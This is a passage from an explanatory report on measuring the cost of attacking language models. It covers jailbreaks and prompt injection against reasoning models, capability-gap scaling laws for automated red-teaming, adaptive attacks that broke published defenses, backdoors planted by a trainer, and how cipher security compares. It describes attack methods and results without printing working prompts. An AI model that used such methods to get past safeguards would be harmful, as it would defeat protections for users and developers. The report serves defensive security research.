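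Counting only final answers gave results similar to OpenAI's. With longer reasoning, the share of planted instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35 to 75 percent, and its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60 to 80 percent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

The gain against planted instructions is small for the compute involved. As the reasoning budget grew 160-fold, the attack's success rate fell from 65 to 25 percent, so an attacker making independent attempts would need about 2.6 times as many. This implies an offense-defense slope of only about 0.2.

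When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for unwanted content, they were more likely to find it when the model reasoned for longer. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of planted instructions that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent. Robustness on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percent across the models.

They explain this with the formula for repeated attempts, counting each token as an attempt. If every token has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, then 100 tokens of reasoning have at least a 1 percent chance of doing so, and 16,000 tokens have at least an 80 percent chance. The assumption of a constant minimum risk is questionable, since a model that has decided to refuse may become less likely to write anything harmful. But the total chance can't fall as the reasoning gets longer, because continuing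 to write can't remove what an attacker has already read.

Wu and colleagues point out that the danger of what appears in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page usually needs the model to act on them, so it does little harm if the reasoning only mentions them. But an attacker who wants a password or instructions for a weapon can use them just as well whether they appear in the reasoning or the answer.

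Hiding the reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a public contest, attackers got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools while they reason can also do damage before they give an answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models they could call outside programs during their reasoning. As one model's reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks it resisted fell from 100 to about 87 percent. The models couldn't actually call any programs, so this is only preliminary evidence about working agents.

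### Images that reasoning can't repair

Reasoning helped much less when OpenAI's researchers used photographs altered to fool other models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate on a version of o1 with vision only from 46 to 39 percent. They argue that reasoning is of little use if the attack has already corrupted the model's representation of the image.

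In one demonstration, a model without adversarial training described an altered photograph of a water bird as a person swimming. McDonald and colleagues gave that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked what the photograph showed. Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. When they instead gave it an adversarially trained model's description, which mentioned a black bird, Claude identified the species correctly when it reasoned for longer.

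Their hypothesis is that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so adversarial training should make later reasoning more valuable. They tested this on three related vision models by altering photographs until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "Cube" for a football. As a defense, they added a sentence that described the object correctly and told the model to rely on the text over the picture. They repeated the sentence as a crude way to add compute. The table gives the average number of attack steps needed when the attacker could make large changes to the picture.

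| Adversarial training | No defensive text | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

For the heavily trained model, an added sentence of a few dozen tokens more than doubled the attacker's effort. When the attacker could make only smaller changes, the sentence also helped the lightly trained model, raising the number of steps from 18.8 to 27.2. However, the sentence gave the model the right answer, which a developer wouldn't have in real use.

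In a more realistic test, models labeled 200 altered photographs. Describing each picture first raised accuracy from 38 to 44.5 percent without adversarial training, from 56 to 65.5 percent with light training, and from 62 to 73 percent with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but they used a strict 1 percent threshold, and the first would have passed the usual 5 percent. The largest gain was nine photographs more than the smallest.

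Better evidence comes from a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, which gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, advises developers to combine defenses during training with defenses at inference. It also partly answers Wu and colleagues' objection, because lengthening the prompt adds compute without producing extra reasoning for an attacker to read.

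### Newer models

Longer reasoning only slightly increased the number of attempts needed to attack GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an automated prompt-injection attacker against Terra at medium reasoning effort, then tested the same attacker against Terra at other settings. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 48.4 percent of 560 test cases at low effort, 45.0 percent at medium and 43.6 percent at high. The success rates of single attempts imply about 5.2 attempts per success at low effort and 5.7 at high.

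*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a much larger effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The model had to piece together a harmful request from information scattered through its input. Averaged over inputs of different lengths, the share of safe replies rose from 27.0 percent at low reasoning effort to 64.6 at medium and 80.4 at high. Going from medium to high would mean an attacker needs about 1.8 times as many attempts, but it more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

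In July 2026, Anthropic published prompt-injection results for three models with extended reasoning ("thinking") off and on. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding (off / on) | Computer use (off / on) | Browsing (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.44% / 7.03% | 6.21% / 7.14% | 17.8% / 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29% / 0.31% | 6.04% / 2.25% | 1.01% / 0.93% |
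| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41% / 0.56% | 0.39% / 0.54% | 4.30% / 3.70% |

Thinking reduced the attack success rate by more than half in two of the nine comparisons, and nearly doubled it for Opus 4.8 in browsing. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much. All the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5, for example, came from one of the 14 scenarios.

Other changes mattered far more. With thinking on, attacks succeeded 8 to 13 times less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. In browsing, Anthropic's strongest safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.08 percent.

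### Paying on every query

If adversarial training uses a fixed amount of compute $F$ and longer reasoning adds $r$ to the compute used for each query, reasoning uses more compute than adversarial training after $F/r$ queries.

Suppose a service answers 100 million queries a month, almost all of them harmless. An attacker needs 50 attempts per success, at 2 cents each. The developer can either spend $1 million on adversarial training or add 1,000 tokens of reasoning to every reply, at 1 cent per reply. Either defense would double the number of attempts an attacker needs, and the developer passes the cost of reasoning on to its customers.

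| | No extra defense | Adversarial training | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the defense, first month | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the defense, first year | $0 | $1 million | $12 million |
| Attempts per success | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker's price per attempt | 2 cents | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| Attacker's cost per success | $1 | $2 | $3 |

Longer reasoning raises the attacker's cost more than training does, because the attacker also pays for the extra tokens. If a successful attack is worth $2.50 to the attacker, longer reasoning makes it unprofitable but training doesn't. If it is worth $50, the attack stays profitable under either defense. At 1,000 successful attacks a month, longer reasoning would cost the attackers an extra $2,000 and ordinary customers $1 million.

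Longer reasoning doesn't raise the attacker's cost in a prompt injection, because the victim pays for the model's reasoning. The attacker pays only to plant the instructions on a page, which many people's agents may read.

The comparison is more favorable to longer reasoning when customers want it anyway, because only reasoning beyond what they would have chosen counts as a security cost. Zaremba and colleagues stress that longer reasoning generally improves a model's answers, whereas defenses such as adversarial training often make ordinary performance worse.

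A developer can also save money by using longer reasoning only for suspicious queries or risky actions. In the example, suppose a cheap filter flags 90 percent of attack attempts and 1 percent of harmless queries. The extra reasoning then costs about $10,000 a month instead of $1 million, and the attacker still needs about 91 attempts per success. But an attacker who learns to get past the filter needs only 50 attempts again.

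## What happens to the cost when AI systems search for the attacks?

Attackers can hand much of their work to language models, and more capable models are better at finding attacks. How much this reduces the effort of an attack depends partly on how capable the attacker's model is relative to the target, and on whether effort is measured in hours, queries or dollars.

### The gap between attacker and target

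*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 500 pairings of language models in which one model attacked the other. The attackers were 22 open models. Safety-trained models usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first removed these refusals with about 1,500 harmful training examples. The targets were the original versions of the same models and five closed models from OpenAI and Google.

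Each attacker had about 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. It used either PAIR, the rewriting attack described earlier, or Crescendo, which works up to the harmful request over several turns. For each combination of attacker and target, the researchers kept the success rate of whichever attack did better.

They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with subjects from physics to law. If the attacker gets a share $a$ of the answers right and the target gets a share $t$, the capability gap is

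$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The gap is zero for equal models and negative when the target is more capable. As the gap changes, the success rate against a given target follows an S-shaped curve. The typical curve across targets is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.5\,\delta+0.7)}}$$

An attacker as capable as its target therefore succeeds on about 67 percent of requests. The rate falls to 42 percent if the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly are half the target's, and to 20 percent if they are a quarter.

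Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how well human testers will do against future models, treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8 percent. The predicted success rate is 87 percent against a target that scores 80 percent, 39 percent against one that scores 95, and 5 percent against one that scores 99. If all requests were equally hard, the person would need about 21 times as many attempts against the target that scores 99 as against one that scores 89.8 to reach the same success rate. Requests vary in difficulty, so the true multiple is probably larger.

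The forecast assumes that people who do well on exams are equally good at jailbreaking, and that they attack much as automated programs do. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people also apply what they learn from one request to the next. They found that attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on social-science subjects such as psychology, but the correlation was high for nearly every subject. Human attackers were still effective in 2026, when AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, though its experts may have had automated help.

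The curve is more worrying for a developer whose model stays in service while attackers' models improve. If a target scores 60 percent and the best freely available attacker scores 40 percent, the predicted attack success rate is 37 percent. If someone then releases an open model that scores 75 percent, the predicted rate against the same target rises to 85 percent. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a new model doesn't stay ahead of freely available attackers for long.

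These attacks are also cheap to run. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $2,000 on fees for all their tests of closed models. They also found that an attacker doesn't need an expensive judge. A better judge helped pick the most promising of 25 prompts but made little difference to whether any of them worked.

### Why more capable models aren't reliably more robust

If success depends on the capability gap, more capable targets should be harder to break. AISI found almost no sign of this when it compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, with their resistance to human-written attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so exam scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

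Both findings can be right because they come from different comparisons. Each curve from Panfilov and colleagues describes one target facing many attackers, so the target's safety training stays the same along the curve. AISI compared targets from different developers, who had put very different amounts of work into defense. Those differences in defense can easily hide the effect of capability.

Panfilov and colleagues' data, fitted separately for each target, show how large such differences can be. An attacker as capable as its target has a fitted success rate of about 2 percent against Llama 2 7B, an old model with unusually strict safety training, and 95 percent against Qwen2.5 32B, a much more capable model. By the same curves, an attacker that scores 25 percent on the exam would succeed on nearly half of the requests against the Qwen model, which scores 56 percent. The strongest attacker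 in the study, which scored 62 percent, would succeed on about 12 percent of requests against the Llama model, which scores 21 percent. The Llama curve fits its data poorly, but the poor fit can't explain a difference this large.

Panfilov and colleagues reported that more capable targets were harder to break, which seems to contradict AISI. However, they left out four early Llama models that didn't fit the trend. The five targets more capable than every attacker were the closed models from OpenAI and Google, whose developers had probably done more safety work. Comparing targets therefore mixes the effect of capability with the effect of defensive effort, so the results for a single target against many attackers are better evidence.

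### Hours, queries and dollars disagree

In February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using about 660,000 queries, which cost about $330. People had spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking the same defense in Anthropic's public demonstration. At $50 an hour, that labor would have cost $185,000, about 560 times as much as the automated search.

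Measured in queries per jailbreak, however, the automated search took nearly four times as much effort as people did. In Anthropic's later bounty, people sent 695,000 queries to a version of the 2025 design and found four universal jailbreaks, or one for every 174,000 queries.

Measuring effort in queries instead of dollars can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. The same automated search took about $210 and 800,000 queries to break the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's defense therefore cost 57 percent more to break, but OpenAI's took 21 percent more queries.

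The dollar figures leave out most of the labor. The UK AI Security Institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. Three weeks of work at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, about 36 times the $330 cost of a search. But an attacker pays this only once, so over 100 searches it adds $120 to each, for a total of $450 per search.

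The institute also developed and ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who set off the classifiers that often would probably be banned, so the number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than the fees.

### Developers' own automated attackers

Developers can search for attacks before release, using as many queries as their budget allows and without risking a ban. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after pretraining.

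GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. It earned rewards for causing failures, such as successful prompt injections, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of prompt-injection scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also outperformed GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had instructed but not trained to attack, while using fewer tokens. Training can therefore make a model a better attacker than its general capability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might not account for this.

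OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports that the training didn't harm the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

A new attacker is a harder test than the one used in training, as it was for KataGo. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded far more often, but against a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and on different tests.

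OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that refusals on its cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5 percent for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. The attacks' success rate therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, so an attacker making independent attempts would need about five times as many to succeed.

The choice of prompts may exaggerate this gain. In the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly. As a check, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra.

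An outside test found a smaller improvement in resistance to prompt injection from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than OpenAI's internal test did. On attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. If every scenario were equally hard, an attacker would need about 3.5 times as many attempts against Astra, compared with 18 times on OpenAI's test. Neither result is enough to calculate an offense-defense slope without figures for the compute that each side used.

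### Which costs fall over time?

AI models are rapidly getting cheaper for both attackers and defenders. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a hard science test fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in mid-2026 (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

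The rate varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3-fold on another.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling six times as fast as the cost of computation. Much of the saving therefore comes from models that need less computation for the same performance. An attack that always takes the same number of FLOPs, such as a gradient search on a particular model, gets cheaper only as fast as computation does. But an attacker who needs a model of a certain ability to write prompts can switch to a more efficient one and get the full saving.

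Other parts of the cost may hardly fall. The table shows a hypothetical attack in which the attacker's own models get 13 times cheaper each year and nothing else changes.

| Part of the cost | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model and judge | $300 | $23 | $2 |
| Fees for querying the target | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Twenty hours of expert work | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
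| Total | $2,400 | $2,123 | $2,102 |

The attacker's models become 169 times cheaper in two years, but the total cost falls by only 12 percent. If the attacker already has a working program and needs no expert, the total falls from $400 to $102, or about fourfold. The fees for querying the target model don't fall with the price of other models, because the attacker has to pay whatever its developer charges. Cheaper computation doesn't reduce the number of queries either.

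Expert work will also get cheaper if AI systems can do more of it. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After refining its attacks on the copy, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including changing the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. When an attacker practices on a copy, the number of queries to the real system is a poor measure of effort because most of the search happens on the copy.

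The 13-fold annual saving applies to a model of fixed ability. If the developer replaces the target with a more capable model, an attacker who keeps using the same model pays less for each attempt but, according to Panfilov and colleagues' curve, succeeds less often. Attackers therefore save the most against models that stay in service for years without new defenses.

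## How far can a measured attack cost be trusted?

A measured attack cost reflects only the best attack anyone has tried. An attack that succeeds with little effort proves that a system is weak, but a failed search or a success that took great effort doesn't prove that it is strong, because an untested method might take far less effort. Ciphers have the same problem in principle, but cryptographers have better reasons to trust their figures.

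### What successes and failures prove

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all possible attacks on a system under a given threat model, and $c(a)$ the expected cost of succeeding with attack $a$. The defender needs to know the cost of the cheapest:

$$C^*=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}c(a)$$

Testers can try only a small subset $\mathcal{T}$ of these attacks, and the cheapest attack in a subset can't cost less than the cheapest overall:

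$$C^*\le\min_{a\in\mathcal{T}}c(a)$$

Every successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on $C^*$. If all the attacks in $\mathcal{T}$ fail within a budget, the testers have evidence that those attacks cost more than the budget, but they have no lower bound on the cost of other attacks. FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,200, for example, covers only random combinations of the techniques in its toolkit.

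Suppose testers try three methods on a language model. The first costs an average of $40,000 per jailbreak, the second costs $12,000, and the third produces no jailbreak after $20,000. The testers report the lowest cost, $12,000. A week later, somebody publishes a fourth method that costs $60. The measured cost has fallen 200-fold although the model hasn't changed, so a published attack cost should include the date it was measured.

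### Twelve defenses that looked strong

The best evidence of how misleading a weak test can be is the failure of 12 published defenses under adaptive attack, mentioned at the start. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose search programs with little computation. The adaptive attacks used much more. The defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections, fell into four groups:

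- **Extra instructions in the prompt (three defenses).** On fixed attacks, success rates had been as low as 1 percent. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.
- **Training on examples of attacks (three defenses).** One had reported a 2 percent success rate, which rose to 96 percent. Attacks on the other two succeeded in every case.
- **Separate detectors (four defenses).** Attacks succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth.
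- **Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about (two defenses).** One failed every time. The other let through 76 percent of attacks from an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95 percent from one who had its full description.

These rates depend partly on the model behind the defense. With GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded 47 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

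They were testing whether the defenses worked, not measuring how much effort it took to break them, but they also recorded the number of queries. The table shows results for prompt injections against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search was limited to 800 queries per case, and the median includes only the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
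|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Marking the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Detector (PromptGuard) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Detector (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Hidden check (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

MELON cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 30 percent to zero, but raised the median effort of a successful adaptive attack by only seven queries. PIGuard raised the median most, to 46 queries. That figure understates the gain because it excludes the 29 percent of cases in which the search found no successful attack. However, PIGuard also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

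Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's advantage therefore came largely from having many people with different ideas.

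Later tests fit the same pattern. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker that learned from the defender's replies. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the code stops this attacker, but one that disguised the leaked information differently might still get past it.

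Some newer defenses restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. One kind sets the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left this kind out of their tests because attacks on it were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Setting the plan in advance guarantees protection for whatever the plan controls, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing cannot provide that guarantee, but these defenses work only for some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the published results for defenses outside the model still came from fixed attacks.

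### Why a cipher's attack cost is easier to trust

A cipher's user can make guessing the key vastly harder at almost no cost. The standard cipher AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, with 10 rounds for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore takes about 40 percent more work to use, but it multiplies the number of possible keys by 2<sup>128</sup>. Against an attacker who can only guess keys, that is an offense-defense slope of

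$$\frac{\ln 2^{128}}{\ln 1.4}\approx 264$$

For adversarially trained language models of a fixed size, Howe and colleagues measured a slope below 1.

Nasr and colleagues draw the same distinction, arguing that a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours is not cryptographically secure, however expensive those 24 hours are. The attacker can rent more processors, and the defender has no easy way to raise the attack time from 24 hours to a million years.

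The number of keys sets only an upper limit on the attacker's work, because there may be a faster attack than trying every key. Confidence that there isn't one comes partly from long public scrutiny. AES has been a standard since 2001, and according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), it has withstood every significant attempt to break it, including extensive private testing by the US National Security Agency.

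Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to see how much safety margin is left. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on a 7-round version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack would still take about 2<sup>89</sup> operations and require the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) suggests that the AI's failure to find a stronger attack, or any attack on the full cipher, may be the more significant result.

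Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, also relies on reductions. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could use the same method to solve a well-known mathematical problem. Researchers can then study a few problems instead of examining every scheme from scratch. But nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Green thinks too few people have studied even the older problems for us to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

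Cryptographers choose key sizes using the best known attacks. Kyber, the basis of the new encryption standard ML-KEM, relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its official security analysis, quoted on The cr.yp.to blog (2026), notes that the best known attacks don't exploit the special structure of its lattices, which leaves open whether a future attack could.

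A reduction also protects only what its proof covers. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published schemes and found eight that failed at their stated settings or did not meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, in which the sender could change the sealed message to any other. In all eight cases the underlying mathematical problem was still hard, but the designers had used it incorrectly.

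### When the figure collapsed anyway

SIKE was a candidate for a US standard meant to protect data even from quantum computers. During the review, researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop.

HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. Anthropic reports that recovering a key from the smallest version now takes 2<sup>38</sup> operations instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. For a larger version, Aumasson puts the reduction at about a millionfold, from a target of 2<sup>128</sup> operations to at most 2<sup>108</sup>. The attack needed no new mathematics but, according to Green, combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed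 the attack and withdrew the scheme.

The attack on HAWK still takes exponentially more work as keys get longer, so HAWK's designers could restore its original strength by doubling the key size, although this would also remove much of its advantage over competing schemes. AI developers have no formula for how much more training or reasoning would make a model as hard to attack as it was before a new jailbreak.

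Cryptographers also often get warning of a problem while attacks are still impossible in practice. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, December 2026) describes a new quantum attack on the lattice standards that would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations. A panel of cryptographers still examined it and advised organizations to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that a single discovery couldn't defeat all of them.

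Neural networks have none of these advantages. Nobody has proved that finding a jailbreak is as hard as some famous problem. Public attempts to break a model don't accumulate for decades, because companies replace their leading models within months and change the safeguards in between. The nearest equivalent of a cipher with fewer rounds is a smaller model, but size alone didn't reliably predict robustness in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

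### What theorists have proved

Theorists have proved that some attacks must take a lot of effort, but mostly for tasks they designed for these proofs. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied a three-step contest. A trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends an input, and a defender either flags the input or answers it. Defense by detection requires the defender to flag any input that the published model would get wrong, while defense by mitigation lets the defender use extra resources to find a right answer instead of flagging the input.

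Detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification, where each input has one right answer. A defender who can find the right answer can compare it with the model's answer to see whether the model was wrong. This doesn't work for tasks with many right answers, such as writing text, because two good answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task on which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain encryption methods are secure.

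The 2025 version counted training examples. A revised version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, counts computation and has two main results. The first concerns classification when one side can use about $S$ operations and the other fewer than $\sqrt{S}$. For any task that a model can learn, there is either an attack that fools every weaker defender or a defense that holds against every weaker attacker. The theorem doesn't determine which exists for a particular task.

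The second result uses a specially built task where each question has a difficulty level and the correct answer is a harder question. Reaching a higher level takes a long series of steps that nobody can skip. The attacker keeps feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions until the level exceeds what the model could have learned in training. Encryption hides the level, so a filter can't tell these questions from ordinary ones. But a defender who computes after seeing the question can carry out the next steps directly.

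Training on this task takes $S$ operations, and the extra work per question is roughly $\sqrt{S}$. If training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, each answer would need about 10<sup>12</sup> more operations, ignoring smaller factors. That is less than a model with 7 billion parameters uses to read 100 tokens. The result proves that inference-time compute can sometimes provide protection that no model fixed in advance can match. But this defender runs a separate calculation instead of reasoning with the trained model, so the proof doesn't show how much effort it takes to jailbreak a chatbot.

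Other proofs show that limits on an attacker's compute protect a classifier in some settings but not in others. In their survey of earlier work, Gluch and Goldwasser cite Garg and colleagues (2020), who used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist every attacker with realistic computing power, though not one with unlimited power. They also cite Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), who found settings in which a realistic attacker does as well as an unlimited one.

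Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a secret weakness in any neural network, so that whoever holds the key can make the model fail on any input by changing it slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only queries the model can detect this weakness. So even when every feasible black-box search fails, someone with the key can still attack the model with almost no effort.

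### Why the measure is still useful

Low measured costs are much more trustworthy than high ones. If a test finds a jailbreak for $60, later attacks can only lower that figure unless the developer changes the system. A measured cost is therefore good evidence for rejecting a defense but weaker evidence for approving one.

Comparisons between systems can also be reliable when the absolute figures aren't. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind FAR.AI's cost estimates, including the number of attempts an attacker makes to confirm a jailbreak, which ranged from 21 to 441. The dollar figures changed roughly in proportion, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The random search and the expert also largely agreed on which combinations of model and subject were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93. However, both used the same 67 techniques, so this agreement doesn't show that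 the ranking would stay the same under a new kind of attack.

Nasr and colleagues' data provide a harder test because they include both fixed and adaptive attacks. Of the four models they tested, GPT-5 Mini was the one against which adaptive search succeeded least often, with every defense and with none. It had also done best against the fixed attacks, none of which worked. The fixed attacks were therefore enough to identify the most robust model, but their success rate of zero greatly understated how often adaptive attacks would succeed against it.

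Measuring effort can also reveal partial improvements that are not visible in success rates. One defense trained a Llama model to resist prompt injections, which cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 35 to 5 percent. Under adaptive search, the success rate fell only from 100 to 96 percent, but the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, so a successful attack took about 2.6 times as much effort.

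Rankings can still change with the type of attack. All three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues used ranked the four versions of Tulu 3 in the same order, but they gave conflicting results on whether safety training had helped Qwen3 4B. A ranking is more trustworthy if it holds across attacks that work in very different ways.

For large models, there is no better evidence of resistance to open-ended attacks than measured attack cost. Existing proofs of robustness cover only special tasks, small changes to an input, or agents with tightly restricted actions. A developer who rejected measured costs would have to rely on attack success rates, which depend on the same attacks and contain less information.

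### What a good report should include

The failures above suggest six requirements for anyone who publishes an attack cost:

1. **Adaptive attackers.** The attackers should know how the defense works and have time to design attacks for it. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to try to break their own defenses by hand, and to make it easy for others to try.
2. **Stated budgets and access.** The report should give the limits on queries, computation, money and hours, and state whether attackers had the weights, saw the model's probabilities or were exempt from bans. It should also list development work separately.
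3. **The whole risk curve.** Readers can then find the cost at the level of risk that concerns them.
4. **Several independent teams.** If teams' costs are independent draws from one distribution, the next team has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of beating all $n$ earlier ones. That is 50 percent after one team and 17 percent after five. New methods and better tools make the true chance higher.
5. **Censored results shown as such.** "More than" the compute actually used is more accurate than the infinite cost that Ehghaghi and colleagues record. Their ten-step gradient attack tried 1,280 candidates per request, compared with 256,000 in the attack's original version.
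6. **A check that the test can detect failures.** The same attackers should also attack an undefended version, and people should check a sample of the judge's decisions. If the attackers can't break the undefended version either, their failure against the defense means little.

A fair comparison between versions also requires the same mix of attackers. In one of the competition's challenges, 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded against a model protected by a detector, compared with 9.3 percent against the same model without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practiced.

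Without full reporting, the same test can support opposite conclusions. If two of five expert teams find a universal jailbreak, and the faster team takes 31 hours, the developer can truthfully say that most expert teams failed. A critic can just as truthfully say that the model was jailbroken in 31 hours.

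## When is an attack costly enough to protect a deployed system?

An attacker who wants money will give up when an attack costs more than it is likely to earn. If a success is worth $V$, the attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding and it costs $C$, the attacker goes ahead when

$$pV>C$$

An attempt that costs $5,000 and works one time in five makes sense only if success is worth more than $25,000. But an attacker who would pay almost anything to cause harm stops only when the attack takes more money, time or skill than they have.

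### Finding a jailbreak once and using it many times

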